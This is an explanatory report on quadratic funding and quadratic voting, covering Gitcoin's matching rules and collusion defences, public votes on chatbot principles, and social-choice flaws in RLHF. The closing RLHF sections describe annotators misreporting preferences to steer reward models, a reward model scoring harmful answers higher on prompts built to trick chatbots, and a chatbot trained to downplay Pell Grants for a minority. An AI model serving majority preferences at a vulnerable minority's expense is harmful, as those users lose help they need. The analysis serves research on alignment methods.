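where Vᵢ′(F) is the value to her of one more dollar of funding. If we add this up over all donors, the right-hand sides sum to S/S = 1. The last dollar is therefore worth $1 in total, which is the condition for efficiency. In the park example, each neighbour gives $1. Another cent from any of them would bring in 9 cents, each worth a ninth of a cent to her.

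The proof assumes that donors act alone, use one account each and care only about their own benefit. It also assumes that the benefit from one project doesn't depend on the funding of another, and that each extra dollar brings less benefit than the last. A bridge doesn't meet that last condition because it is of little use until it is finished, so Buterin and his colleagues suggest letting donors withdraw their money until a project reaches its target. They also assume that donors know one another's preferences, though they think the result doesn't depend heavily on this.

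The most demanding assumption is that somebody will pay for an unlimited match and that donors won't consider its cost. If the nine neighbours had to pay for the match through equal taxes and took this into account, they would give less, and the park would end up with about $23, which is still far better than $1. The problem is smaller when each project benefits only a few of the taxpayers, and it disappears if an outside philanthropist pays.

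### When the fund is limited

Philanthropists don't have unlimited money either. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl therefore propose paying only a fraction α of each match:

funding = donations + α × (F − donations).

If α is one half, a small extra donation to the park brings in five times its amount instead of nine, and the park gets $25 instead of $81. With many donors, the last dollar given to any project is worth about 1/α dollars in total. All projects are then underfunded to roughly the same degree, so the organisers would gain little by moving money between them.

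*Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) describes the version of quadratic funding used by Gitcoin, an online platform that funds open-source software and other public goods. Companies and foundations supply a fixed pool for each round, usually between $50,000 and $200,000, and organisers vet the projects. After the round, the organisers calculate each project's match and scale all the matches up or down so that they add up to the pool. Most rounds also limit the share that any one project can take.

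Scaling makes projects compete for the matching pool. Suppose the pool is $100. A garden has nine donors of $1, so its full match is $72. A workshop has four donors of $4, so its full match is $48. After scaling, the garden gets $60 and the workshop gets $40. If the garden then finds nine more donors of $1, its full match rises to $306, and the workshop's share of the pool falls to about $14 even though its supporters have given as much as before.

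### Fake donors and loyal friends

Splitting a donation among several accounts increases the match under QF for the same reason that splitting credits increases a voter's influence under quadratic voting, but under QF the attacker can take the proceeds in cash. Buterin and his colleagues imagine a fund that pays a tenth of each match, and a fraudster who gives $1 from each of 20 accounts to a project she owns. They calculate that she gets back 0.1 × 20² = $40, and that such fraud is profitable only with more than ten accounts. But this leaves out part of her own donations. By their full formula, she gets back $58, and even two accounts would make a small profit.

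Real people can also collude. If 100 people each give $1,000 to a sham project and share the proceeds, each profits by roughly $9,000. But someone who secretly gives nothing and still collects her share does about $800 better, so the group may fall apart. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* shows that project owners can also back each other. Suppose the fund pays matches in full, and Kim and Lou each have $100. If both split their money evenly between their two projects, each project gets $200, compared with $100 if each gives only to their own. If Kim splits evenly but Lou puts all his money into his own project, Kim's gets only $50.

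To guard against manipulation, Gitcoin encouraged donors to verify themselves through its Passport identity checks, and one of its 2025 rounds used a private voting system designed to prevent collusion. Buterin and his colleagues also suggested auditing small groups that receive large matches and letting people pay to reduce a project's funding. The second idea would turn any citizen into a "vigilante enforcer" against fraud, but would also let people attack projects they merely dislike.

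These checks don't address honest donors who give out of loyalty. Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteers who had managed Gitcoin rounds. Six complained that QF favoured the most popular projects too much, and several called it a "popularity contest". Donors didn't have time to read every description, so they gave to projects they knew, and good marketing could bring in more money than good work. But one manager said marketing worked only once or twice, because donors eventually noticed if a project didn't deliver.

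The same problem has appeared outside Gitcoin. In 2026, the Tor Project, which makes privacy software, used QF to divide money among ten projects. According to TechRadar's *Tor Project proved a crowd of small givers can bankroll internet freedom*, 580 people gave about $27,000, and the projects received $174,536 in total. An iPhone browser got about $111,000 of that. The organisers said that better-known projects had an advantage, though the browser may also have been the most useful.

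Miller and colleagues proved that QF overfunds a project if its donors care about one another. Suppose each of the nine neighbours cares as much about the other eight combined as about herself. Each then gives $4 instead of $1, and the park gets $324, four times the efficient amount. At that size the park costs as much as it is worth to the nine, leaving no net gain. This calculation counts each person's own benefit once and ignores the pleasure she takes in her neighbours' enjoyment, a convention Miller and colleagues defend as a way to avoid double counting.

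### Discounting donors who are alike

One remedy is to pay a smaller match when a project's donors have close ties. To see how this works, it helps to write the match as a sum over pairs of donors:

F − donations = the sum of 2√(cᵢcⱼ) over all pairs i, j.

Nine donors of $1 form 36 pairs, and each pair draws $2, which gives the $72.

*Pairwise-bounded matching*, which Buterin proposed in 2019, reduces a pair of donors' match by a larger proportion the more their donations overlap. Let T be the sum of √(cᵢcⱼ) over every project that both donors support, where cᵢ and cⱼ are their donations to that project. The organisers choose a number M and multiply the pair's match on each project by M/(M + T). The pair can therefore never draw more than 2M from the fund, however much they give.

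Miller and colleagues compare groups instead of individuals. Their *connection-oriented matching* takes four steps:

1. Assign donors to groups. A donor may belong to several, with weights that add up to 1.
2. For each pair of groups, ignore anyone who belongs to both.
3. Multiply each remaining donation by the donor's weight in her group, and add up the results on each side.
4. Multiply the two sums, take the square root and double it. The project's match is the total over all pairs of groups.

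If every donor is her own group, this gives the same result as ordinary QF. Gitcoin had little information about its donors' social ties, so it used the projects as groups. Someone who gives $1 to each of two projects belongs half to one group and half to the other.

Suppose four people each give $1 to an orchard and $1 to the same tool library. Another four each give $1 to a skatepark and $1 to a second project, each choosing a different one. The table shows the match for the orchard and the skatepark before any scaling, with M set to 2.

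| Rule | Orchard (tightly connected donors) | Skatepark (diverse donors) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QF | $12 | $12 |
| Pairwise-bounded matching | $6 | $8 |
| Connection-oriented matching | $0 | $6 |

Each pair of orchard donors overlaps on two projects, so T is 2 and the pair's match falls by half. Each pair of skatepark donors overlaps only on the skatepark, so T is 1 and the match falls by a third. Under the connection-oriented rule, the orchard gets no match, because its donors all belong to the same two groups and nobody is left after the second step. Each skatepark donor also belongs to a group that none of the others shares, and has a weight of one half in that group, so each of the six pairs draws $1.

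Gitcoin arrived at this version after some failures. Miller and colleagues' first formula took an extra square root whenever two groups had ties. Real groups overlapped so much that this applied to nearly every donation, and projects ended up with almost equal amounts. Gitcoin then looked for social ties in public blockchain records of event attendance and group membership, but only about 20 per cent of donors had any.

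Another version put donors in the same group only if they had supported exactly the same set of projects. Colluders could defeat it if each gave a trivial amount to a different extra project. If the orchard's four donors had given a cent each to four different projects instead of $1 to the tool library, they would have kept their full $12. Under the final version, which weights groups by how much a donor gives, the same trick would draw only about 12 cents.

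### Did it work better?

Between late 2023 and the time of the study, Gitcoin ran 38 rounds in which managers could choose the matching rule. They chose connection-oriented matching, or a mixture of it and ordinary QF, in 32 of those rounds (84 per cent). These 32 rounds distributed about $4 million of the $4.5 million total. Miller and colleagues report an adoption rate of 89 per cent, which is closer to the share of the money than to the share of the rounds.

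All eight interviewees thought the new rule distributed money better, and five said it gave a clearer picture of which projects would benefit the community. But four worried that people now had less reason to take part. Under ordinary QF, people had been excited that a dollar might bring a project $100, and projects had worked hard to attract donors. With the new rule, a donation might add nothing to the match. Two other managers saw this as an advantage, because donors and projects had to look beyond their own favourites.

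Eight interviews can show why managers liked the rule, but not whether the money went to better projects. The researchers also had a stake in QF, since Weyl helped invent it and one member of the team had worked part-time for Gitcoin.

Miller and colleagues also simulated 25 donors in five groups of five, knowing what the project was worth to each donor. They varied how much donors cared about others and whether they cared mainly about their own group. Connection-oriented matching produced more total value than ordinary QF at every level of sympathy they tested, even when donors cared equally about everyone and group membership therefore gave no information about who cared for whom. But the simulations had only one project and an unlimited fund, so they didn't test competition for a fixed pool, which is where the managers saw the problem.

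In October 2025, the donation platform Giveth ran a funding round with Gitcoin's support and searched by hand for fake accounts that had passed its eligibility checks. Once it had applied connection-oriented matching, excluding suspicious donors made no practical difference, so it left the results unchanged. This is some evidence that the matching rule limits the influence of fake accounts, but Giveth could only test it against accounts it had identified.

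### Does it punish real communities?

One manager whom Miller and colleagues interviewed pointed out that people may support the same projects because those projects are good. If several donors watch two teams deliver useful work year after year and independently decide to fund both, the rule treats them like a clique. The orchard's four donors could have made their choices this way without ever meeting, and their donations would still get no match.

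Miller and colleagues attribute this flaw to Gitcoin's use of projects as groups. A company could group people by department instead, and a city could group them by neighbourhood, so that people wouldn't lose their match just for making the same choices. Miller and colleagues also kept ordinary QF as an option and let managers average the two results. With equal weights, the orchard would get $6 and the skatepark $9.

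Better groups would help donors who agree by coincidence, but not a community that really shares a need. If a city uses neighbourhoods as groups and only one neighbourhood wants a clinic, the clinic gets no match, no matter how many residents donate or how much they need it. Averaging would restore part of the match, but also part of what a clique could gain. The rule suits a fund that wants to support projects with broad appeal, but is a poor choice for one that wants to help minorities with strong preferences.

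### Gitcoin in 2026

Gitcoin had distributed more than $60 million through its grants programme by June 2026 (Gitcoin, 2026), but it was already relying less on QF. Gitcoin's *Announcing* (2025) describes the programme's 24th edition, in October 2025, which divided about $1.8 million using several methods. In the QF round that Giveth ran, 1,028 donors gave $29,739 to 55 projects, according to Gitcoin. The matching pool was $200,000, so the fund added nearly $7 for each dollar that donors gave. Ten projects received the maximum match of $10,000 each, half the pool in total, so both the limit and the formula influenced the results.

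Gitcoin also had financial problems. In May 2025 it closed the unit that built its grants software, because the unit's costs had exceeded its revenue for some time (Gitcoin, 2025). In early 2026, Mathilda DV.eth (2026) warned in *Gitcoin d/acc 2026 Funding Initiative* that a general grants programme could "drift toward irrelevance", and proposed replacing the large rounds with smaller campaigns that had selected projects, explicit criteria and payments tied to milestones. A later budget report, *Gitcoin DAO* (MathildaDV, 2026), confirmed that the organisation was winding down Gitcoin Grants.

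Gitcoin soon changed its plan again. In a budget request in July 2026, it said it would build an app to help people find local businesses, events and volunteer work, and would move its funding towards local projects. It still had $10.2 million in its matching pool and planned to keep using QF, but for people outside the blockchain world. It scheduled the first round under the new strategy for October.

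## What happens when people use quadratic voting to decide how an AI should behave?

AI companies have asked thousands of people how chatbots should behave, but have rarely measured how strongly those people feel. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, ran an early public consultation with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into AI. They asked people to help write a *constitution*, a list of principles that developers train a language model to follow.

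Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults for *Collective Constitutional AI*. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's statements and could add their own after casting 30 votes. They submitted 1,127 statements, which the organisers cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense and requests that training couldn't meet.

Software then sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it, multiplied by the share of the other. If 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other agreed, the score was 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. Anthropic (2023) published the resulting constitution of 75 principles. A model that Huang and colleagues trained on it showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own constitution, and had about the same ability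 in language and maths.

Multiplying the shares protects a large group that disagrees with the other on many questions, but not a small minority that a single rule would badly harm. If 2 per cent of each group voted against such a rule and everyone else agreed, it would score 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.96, as high as any statement scored in the real vote. Strength of preference didn't count, and a "pass" lowered the score as much as a "disagree".

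OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes a similar document called the Model Spec. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts, explained their choices and rated a set of criteria. An AI model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with theirs about 80 per cent of the time. Researchers and AI models then proposed changes based on the disagreements, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

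A ranking is an ordinal ballot, so someone who found the last-ranked response slightly clumsy could submit the same ranking as someone who found it dangerous. The written explanations may have shown the difference, and researchers did use them, but OpenAI describes no rule for giving strong preferences more weight.

More recent exercises have collected some information about how strongly people feel. Anthropic (2026) asked 51,993 Americans to choose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17, which works like a small vote budget. It also asked them to rate their worry about 20 possible harms on a five-point scale. Anthropic found that where Americans disagreed, they differed mostly in how strongly they felt. But in its main figures, Anthropic counts everyone above the bottom of the scale as "worried", so the 64 per cent who worry about job loss include people who are only somewhat worried.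 The survey was also about AI in general and didn't ask people to choose rules for Claude.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* describes six online dialogues in 2025 with over 10,000 people from more than 70 countries. The project combined their answers partly through "bridging", which favours positions shared across different groups. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) credits the company's staff, outside reviewers and several Claude models, but no public vote. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) lists collective alignment among the feedback methods the company is investing in.

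### A vote on political video

Researchers have tried quadratic voting on AI behaviour with Inclusive.AI, a platform where people discuss a question and then vote with tokens. In *Aligning AI with Public Values*, Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2025) recruited 114 people in the United States who already used AI tools. The participants discussed a description by OpenAI's GPT-4 of a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate, first with a chatbot and then with one another. They then had 48 hours to vote on four options: keep the model as it was, have it give more specific facts, add a way for users to give feedback, or have it analyse the speakers' emotions.

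The platform randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Two groups used quadratic voting, so 4 tokens on an option counted as 2 votes, while in the other two they counted as 4 votes. Under each rule, every voter in one group had the same number of tokens. In the other group, 20 per cent of the voters held 80 per cent of the tokens, to imitate the influence of early adopters.

Sharma and colleagues call the comparison rule "weighted" when they describe the experiment and "ranked" when they report the results. "Weighted" fits better, because participants divided tokens among the options, and a ranking would not have recorded how strongly they preferred each one. The table shows how the average voter in each group divided their tokens.

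| Group | Keep the model | More facts | User feedback | Analyse emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal tokens (29 people) | 8.1% | 43.0% | 15.2% | 26.0% |
| Quadratic, unequal tokens (30) | 11.9% | 32.7% | 21.9% | 30.8% |
| Weighted, equal tokens (27) | 11.9% | 39.4% | 19.0% | 29.3% |
| Weighted, unequal tokens (28) | 14.0% | 40.4% | 18.8% | 24.2% |

The rows add up to less than 100 per cent, which Sharma and colleagues don't explain. The options came in the same order in all four groups: more facts, analysing emotions, user feedback and keeping the model. The averages therefore give no sign that the voting rule changed the decision.

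Sharma and colleagues don't give the final tallies, which could look different where tokens were unequal. If 20 per cent of voters hold 80 per cent of the tokens, each of them has 16 times as many as any other voter. If all voters split their tokens in the same proportions, each large holder casts 16 times as many votes as a small holder under the weighted rule, but only 4 times as many under the quadratic rule. The large holders' share of all votes then falls from 80 to 50 per cent. The table can't show this effect because it counts every voter's split equally, however many tokens they had. For the same reason, it can't support the paper's claim that early adopters narrowed the gap between user feedback and analysing emotions.

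In theory, a weighted rule encourages people to put all their tokens on one option, while a quadratic rule encourages them to spread their tokens out. We can check this roughly by squaring the share of tokens a voter gives to each of the four options and adding up the results. The sum is 1 if she puts everything on one option and 0.25 if she splits her tokens evenly. The published averages and standard deviations imply a typical sum of about 0.43 in both weighted groups, and 0.52 and 0.46 in the quadratic groups. People concentrated their tokens slightly more under quadratic voting, the opposite of what the theory predicts, but with about 30 people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

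The rules more clearly affected how people judged the process. Sharma and colleagues report that quadratic voting and equal tokens each made people more confident that the distribution of power wouldn't lead to unexpected outcomes, by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale. Equal tokens also raised ratings of political equality by about 0.8 points. But overall satisfaction was lowest, at 3.89, in the group with both quadratic voting and equal tokens, and highest, at 4.17, in the group with quadratic voting and unequal tokens. The researchers compared many ratings across small groups, so some differences probably arose by chance. Each participant used only one rule, so they couldn't compare it with another.

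No group in the experiment used one person, one vote, so Sharma and colleagues go further than their evidence when they write that quadratic voting gave marginalised people significantly more influence than that system. OpenAI supported the research with a grant, but no developer had to follow the votes, and some participants doubted that anyone would act on them. The voters had little reason to vote strategically, so the study can't show how people would behave if a real product depended on the result.

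### The earlier experiment

Sharma, Kwon and colleagues had already tried the platform in *Inclusive.AI* with 183 people, including people with visual impairments and people from countries such as Bangladesh, India and Pakistan. Participants discussed stereotypes in a picture that OpenAI's DALL-E had made from the prompt "A nurse is helping a CEO", then voted on whether to leave the model unchanged, let it use more information about the user, have it track users' preferences, or add tags to requests. The four groups used the same combinations of voting rule and token distribution as in the later study. The published averages cover 102 of the participants.

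| Group | Keep the model | More user information | Track preferences | Add tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal tokens (26 people) | 16.3% | 16.0% | 32.2% | 25.8% |
| Quadratic, unequal tokens (24) | 9.0% | 14.9% | 33.6% | 26.5% |
| Weighted, equal tokens (27) | 14.8% | 25.5% | 32.0% | 21.0% |
| Weighted, unequal tokens (25) | 11.3% | 28.0% | 30.1% | 23.4% |

Tracking preferences came first in all four rows here. According to the paper's abstract, different voting rules led to different winners, but that may be true of the final tallies or of the other participants. The rule did seem to affect second place, which went to tags under quadratic voting and to more user information under the weighted rule. The difference between the two rules was statistically significant in a simple comparison (p = 0.02), but not once the researchers allowed the rule's effect to depend on how the tokens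 were distributed.

People's opinions of quadratic voting were also mixed. They rated it fairer than the weighted rule and were more likely to say it gave their voice meaning when tokens were equal. But they rated it lower for participatory democracy and civil liberties.

### Protecting people whom a default harms

Both experiments asked about changes that affected most participants in similar ways. Counting intensity would matter more if a default harmed a few people badly and most users hardly noticed it. Sharma and colleagues give the example of Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers who describe things to them. The app added an AI feature based on GPT-4, and the feature then stopped describing people in pictures. Blind users protested because nobody had consulted them about a change that disrupted their daily lives.

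Suppose 1,000 people, 10 of them blind, vote on 25 rules, with 100 credits each. One rule would let the model describe people in photographs. The ten blind voters spend all their credits on it and cast 100 votes in favour. Forty others worry about the privacy of the people photographed and spend 4 credits each, casting 80 votes against. If the other 950 people don't vote on it, the rule passes. If everyone who voted on it had cast one vote, it would have lost by 40 to 10.

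But the rule fails if just 21 of those 950 people cast one vote each against it. That could easily happen if people use up leftover credits, as Quarfoot and colleagues suspected they did in their survey.

An equal budget also limits how much intensity can count. Someone who spreads 100 credits evenly over 25 rules casts 2 votes on each, while someone who puts them all on one rule casts 10. With n rules, concentrating credits this way gives √n times as many votes on the chosen rule. In the 25-rule case, if all the other voters spread their credits evenly and opposed the rule, its supporters would have to make up more than a sixth of the electorate to win, and blind people are a far smaller minority than that.

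Organisers could give more credits to the people whom a decision affects most, and Sharma and colleagues propose giving extra voting power to underrepresented groups, depending on the question. But quadratic voting makes this ineffective, because doubling a person's votes takes four times as many credits. If the 990 sighted voters each cast 2 votes against the rule, ten blind voters would need about 39,600 credits each to win. Organisers who gave them that many credits would in effect be deciding the question themselves.

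Extra credits would also have to count only on the relevant question, or blind voters would gain influence over unrelated rules. Organisers would have to decide who else is affected. The people in the photographs also have a stake, and many may never have used the app.

### Who should vote?

Existing exercises have had different rules about who can take part. Huang and colleagues excluded people who had never heard of generative AI (systems that produce text or images), because pilot tests without this filter had produced poor data. OpenAI required participants to read English. Anthropic's survey included people who don't use AI at all, and 70 per cent of them worried about job loss, compared with 54 per cent of people who used AI at work every day. Giving voting credits only to people who use AI could therefore change the result.

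Organisers also have to choose between inviting a sample and letting anyone vote. A random sample keeps out fake accounts and makes it hard for campaigners to get their supporters in, but a sample of 1,000 may include only a handful of people from a small minority. The Collective Intelligence Project uses *stratified sampling*, which sets the number of participants from each of several groups in advance, but this helps only if the organisers already know which groups matter.

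An open vote lets anyone who thinks a rule affects them take part, but organisers would have to identify voters all over the world. Sharma and colleagues suggest using biometrics, identity documents or reputation scores, which raise the same privacy and exclusion problems here as elsewhere.

Even with perfect identity checks, an open vote would attract organised campaigns. Suppose 10,000 people vote, and a campaign persuades 500 of them to spend all their credits on making the model refuse to discuss some subject, casting 10 votes each. The other 9,500 cast 2 votes each, and 60 per cent of them oppose the restriction. The restriction passes by 12,600 votes to 11,400, although it would have lost by 5,700 to 4,300 if everyone had one vote. The people running the vote couldn't reject the campaigners' ballots just for putting every credit on one rule, because people seriously harmed by the current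 default would fill in identical ballots.

### What should be on the ballot?

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats writing a constitution as an election in which the candidates are values and the several winners together form the constitution. This draws attention to how the principles fit together. Voters could easily pass one rule requiring a model to describe photographs in full and another forbidding it to reveal anything about a stranger's appearance. Credits make people choose which rules matter most to them, but they don't show how voters would resolve such a conflict.

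OpenAI had a similar problem. It says its participants judged each behaviour in isolation, so they could support letting the model write erotica without considering children's safety. One solution is to make voters consider the conflict by putting complete alternatives on the ballot, such as "describe everyone", "describe everyone but never name them" and "describe no one".

Duplicate statements are a particular danger under quadratic voting. A voter with 100 credits can cast 10 votes for a single principle about honesty. If the ballot contains four wordings of that principle, she can spend 25 credits on each and cast 5 votes for each, or 20 in total. If organisers merge the wordings after the vote and add up the votes, her support counts double. If they don't, each wording gets only half the votes a single one would have got, and all four could lose. Organisers would therefore have to merge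 similar statements before anyone votes. Huang and colleagues merged some statements only after the vote, which did less harm because their voters had no budget to split.

Their participants also cast an average of only 34 votes each, on a list that grew to 275 statements. A voter can't divide credits sensibly among hundreds of proposals she hasn't read. It would make more sense to use agree-or-disagree votes to find the principles that nearly everyone accepts, and save quadratic voting for a short list of disputed ones.

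Whoever draws up the list of options has a lot of power, even without adding decoys. In both Inclusive.AI experiments, participants chose among only four options. A narrow group drawing up the list could miss a question. In the earlier experiment's discussions, participants from the Global South remarked that the nurse and the chief executive were standing strangely close together, a concern the Americans didn't raise.

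The list would also need regular revision. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) suggests periodically asking affected populations for their preferences, because AI systems and public attitudes change. If people could save credits between votes, a small minority could save its credits for the question that matters most to it, but a patient campaign could do the same.

### Which rules should voters be unable to change?

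Some people want to control how a model treats other people. Suppose campaigners want a chatbot to refuse to discuss contraception with anyone. As in the two towns that voted on marriage, the credits people spend don't distinguish the campaigners from equally passionate people who need the information, even though those who need it have far more at stake.

Personal settings can remove some of these conflicts. Someone who doesn't want to read about contraception could block the subject in her own account. OpenAI says it invests in personalisation because no single set of behaviours will suit everyone. People would still need to vote on the defaults, which many never change, and on cases in which one person's setting affects somebody else.

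Developers already give the public little influence over some rules. OpenAI ranks its rules by authority and says it is less likely to adopt public proposals about higher-ranked rules, especially those that apply across its whole platform. This could prevent a campaign from voting away a safety rule. It also lets the company decide which rules are too important for the public to change, and only 15 per cent of Americans in Anthropic's survey said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used.

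Another approach is to limit the harm a vote can do. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and Si (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, derive methods that maximise total value while capping the harm to any individual or group. Such a cap could protect people who need advice on contraception, however many credits its opponents spent. But someone has to decide before the vote what counts as harm. Blind users could say they are harmed when a model refuses to describe people in photographs, and the people photographed could object that being described harms them.

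## Can strength of preference be counted in training an AI model?

If a public vote settled the rules for an AI model, developers would still have to train the model to follow them, and much of that training relies on human judgements. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people called annotators see two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a *reward model*, a program that gives higher scores to outputs that people tend to choose. They then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring outputs without moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

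Each comparison is a small ordinal ballot, and developers usually pool the ballots of many annotators. Suppose answer A is worth 0.1 more than answer B to 60 per cent of annotators, while B is worth 0.5 more than A to the other 40 per cent. Among 100 annotators, choosing B over A gains 20 and loses 6, so B is efficient. But if everyone reliably picks her favourite, A wins 60 per cent of the comparisons. The usual reward model assumes that people choose A with probability

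e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)),

where r is an answer's score. To match the 60 per cent, A's score has to be about 0.41 higher than B's. B's supporters could care a hundred times as much without changing a single choice or score.

### When mistakes carry information

Annotators make mistakes, and they may make more of them when they barely prefer one answer to another. In *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang assume that an annotator comparing two answers picks the one she prefers with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)). In this formula, d is how much more that answer is worth to her, on a scale from 0 to 1, and β measures how reliably she chooses. If β is 4.6, she picks an answer worth 0 over one worth 1 only 1 per cent of the time.

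| Reliability | A's supporters who choose A | B's supporters who choose B | A's share of all choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 4.6 | 61% | 91% | 40% |
| β = 20 | 88% | nearly 100% | 53% |
| No mistakes | 100% | 100% | 60% |

When annotators are least reliable, B gets the higher score because its supporters make fewer mistakes. Developers learn less about how strongly people prefer an option from careful annotators than from careless ones.

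This works only if mistakes depend on how much people care. Annotators also make mistakes because they are tired or the instructions are vague. Someone who cares deeply about getting good medical advice but can't tell which of two answers is correct will look indifferent.

### The Borda count again

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that RLHF implicitly applies a voting rule, Borda count, when developers compare all pairs of outputs equally often. The reward model then ranks the outputs by the average share of comparisons that each one wins against the others.

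They imagine a company that trains a chatbot to help with college applications. Most of its customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less often. This slightly improves the service for most customers but badly harms the few who need the money.

RLHF can also fail when the majority prefers the answer with the highest total value. Suppose annotators value three answers as follows and always choose the one they value more in any pair.

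| Annotators | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | 3 | 2 |

If developers compare only A and B, A wins. If they add C, A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with each rival. B wins 40 per cent against A and 100 per cent against C, an average of 70 per cent, so B gets the top score even though A has the highest total value and beats both rivals by majority. Whoever chooses which outputs to compare can therefore change which one scores highest, much as a chair can change the result of a vote by adding decoys to the agenda.

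A's supporters could make A win by lying. If they all claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40 per cent and A would win. A would win even if only slightly more than a third of them lied. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have this kind of incentive to lie.

They also proved that no method can always rank outputs by total value using only error-free comparisons. Numerical ratings would solve this problem, since a model fitted to them by ordinary regression learns the average value of each output. But ratings would encourage annotators to exaggerate, as graded ballots encourage voters to.

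They propose a reward model that estimates a range of values for each output, so that developers can see where annotators disagree. They tested it on data in which some annotators had judged how helpful answers were and others how harmless. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25 per cent of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. A cautious version of the new model, which penalised answers with a wide range of values, did so for 13 per cent. The new model is useful for detecting disagreements, but developers still can't reliably use it to tell which side cares more.

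### How much value can training lose?

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by an alignment method's *distortion*, which is the worst-case ratio of the highest average value any permitted model could achieve to the average value the trained model achieves. A distortion of 2 means that training can lose half the possible value.

Some loss is unavoidable even with unlimited comparisons. Suppose 19 per cent of people value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0. The other 81 per cent value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. If β is 4.6, every answer, including A, wins almost exactly half its comparisons. Developers therefore can't pick out A from the data, although its average value is 0.19 and that of the others is 0.08.

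This happens because a person's choices can't become much more reliable once she already cares a lot. Someone with 0.1 at stake picks her favourite 61 per cent of the time, which is 11 percentage points above chance. Someone with ten times as much at stake picks hers 99 per cent of the time, or 49 points above chance. Ten times the intensity therefore counts only about 4.3 times as much.

If each annotator makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

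(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.34 when β is 4.6. If developers let the model move as far as they like from its earlier behaviour, the results for RLHF put its worst case between 2.34 and 5.5.

The worst case gets much worse when the model has to stay close to its earlier behaviour. Suppose 96 per cent of people value C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0, while 4 per cent value B at 1 and the others at 0. C is best, but the original model almost never produces it, so training can only choose between A and B. On average, people value A nearly five times as much as B. But if nearly all the comparisons involve C, the reward model mainly learns how A and B do against C. A beats C in 4.4 per cent of their comparisons and B beats C in 4.9 per cent, because a few people strongly prefer B. Training therefore favours B, and RLHF gives an intense minority too much weight in this example.

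*Nash learning from human feedback* is a proposed alternative that doesn't use scores. It looks for a mix of outputs that wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against any other mix that developers allow. Gölz and colleagues proved that its distortion never exceeds the 2.34 in the formula, even when the model has to stay close to its earlier behaviour. But it doesn't recover intensity that the choices didn't reveal. With the reliable annotators in the first example, it would choose A every time, as RLHF would.

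These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues don't estimate how much value any real chatbot has lost. The example with C depends on comparing outputs that the original model rarely produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared outputs come from the original model. The average can also be good when a minority is badly served, and *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) considers distortion group by group.

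### Is training an election?

Vincent Conitzer, who had earlier helped design refunds for VCG auctions, co-wrote a 2024 position paper with Rachel Freedman and others. It argued that social choice theory should guide how developers deal with diverse human feedback. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) supports that position, arguing that every method of learning from preferences implies some collective decision rule. On this view, developers use a voting rule even if they never think about voting, and it is usually something like the Borda count.

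Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig pointed out limits to the analogy with elections in a 2024 paper. An election has a short list of candidates, while a language model can produce an enormous number of related outputs, and the model changes as developers collect more data. A reward model therefore has to predict how people would judge outputs that nobody has compared. These differences are a good reason not to assume that theorems about elections apply unchanged to RLHF. But they don't solve the problem in the first example, where pooling hides intensity even though there are only two answers.

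### Annotators with an agenda

Hired annotators may have little reason to lie about a product they will never use. The risk of dishonest feedback is greater when it comes from people who care how the model behaves. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that fit a separate reward model to each annotator. This keeps more information about individuals than pooling their feedback does, but it lets annotators exaggerate.

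In one of their examples, two annotators judge answers by two features, say detail and warmth. The first cares only about detail and the second only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both features, while answer B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. A's total value is 1 and B's is 0.75, so A wins if both annotators are honest. If the first annotator chooses as though he disliked warmth as much as he likes detail, A's apparent total falls to 0.5 and B wins. He gains 0.25 and the other annotator loses 0.5. In the worst case, a single dishonest annotator can destroy almost all the value training could have produced.

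Preventing this completely would mean accepting a very weak guarantee about the outcome. Under the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, any strategy-proof voting rule that uses rankings and no chance makes one voter a dictator when there are three or more possible outcomes. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this theorem, and a version that allows random choices, to prove that a strategy-proof training method with k annotators can't guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible total value. With 100 annotators, that is 1 per cent. For example, a dictator might choose an outcome worth 1 to him and nothing to anyone else over one worth almost 1 to him and 1 to each of the others.

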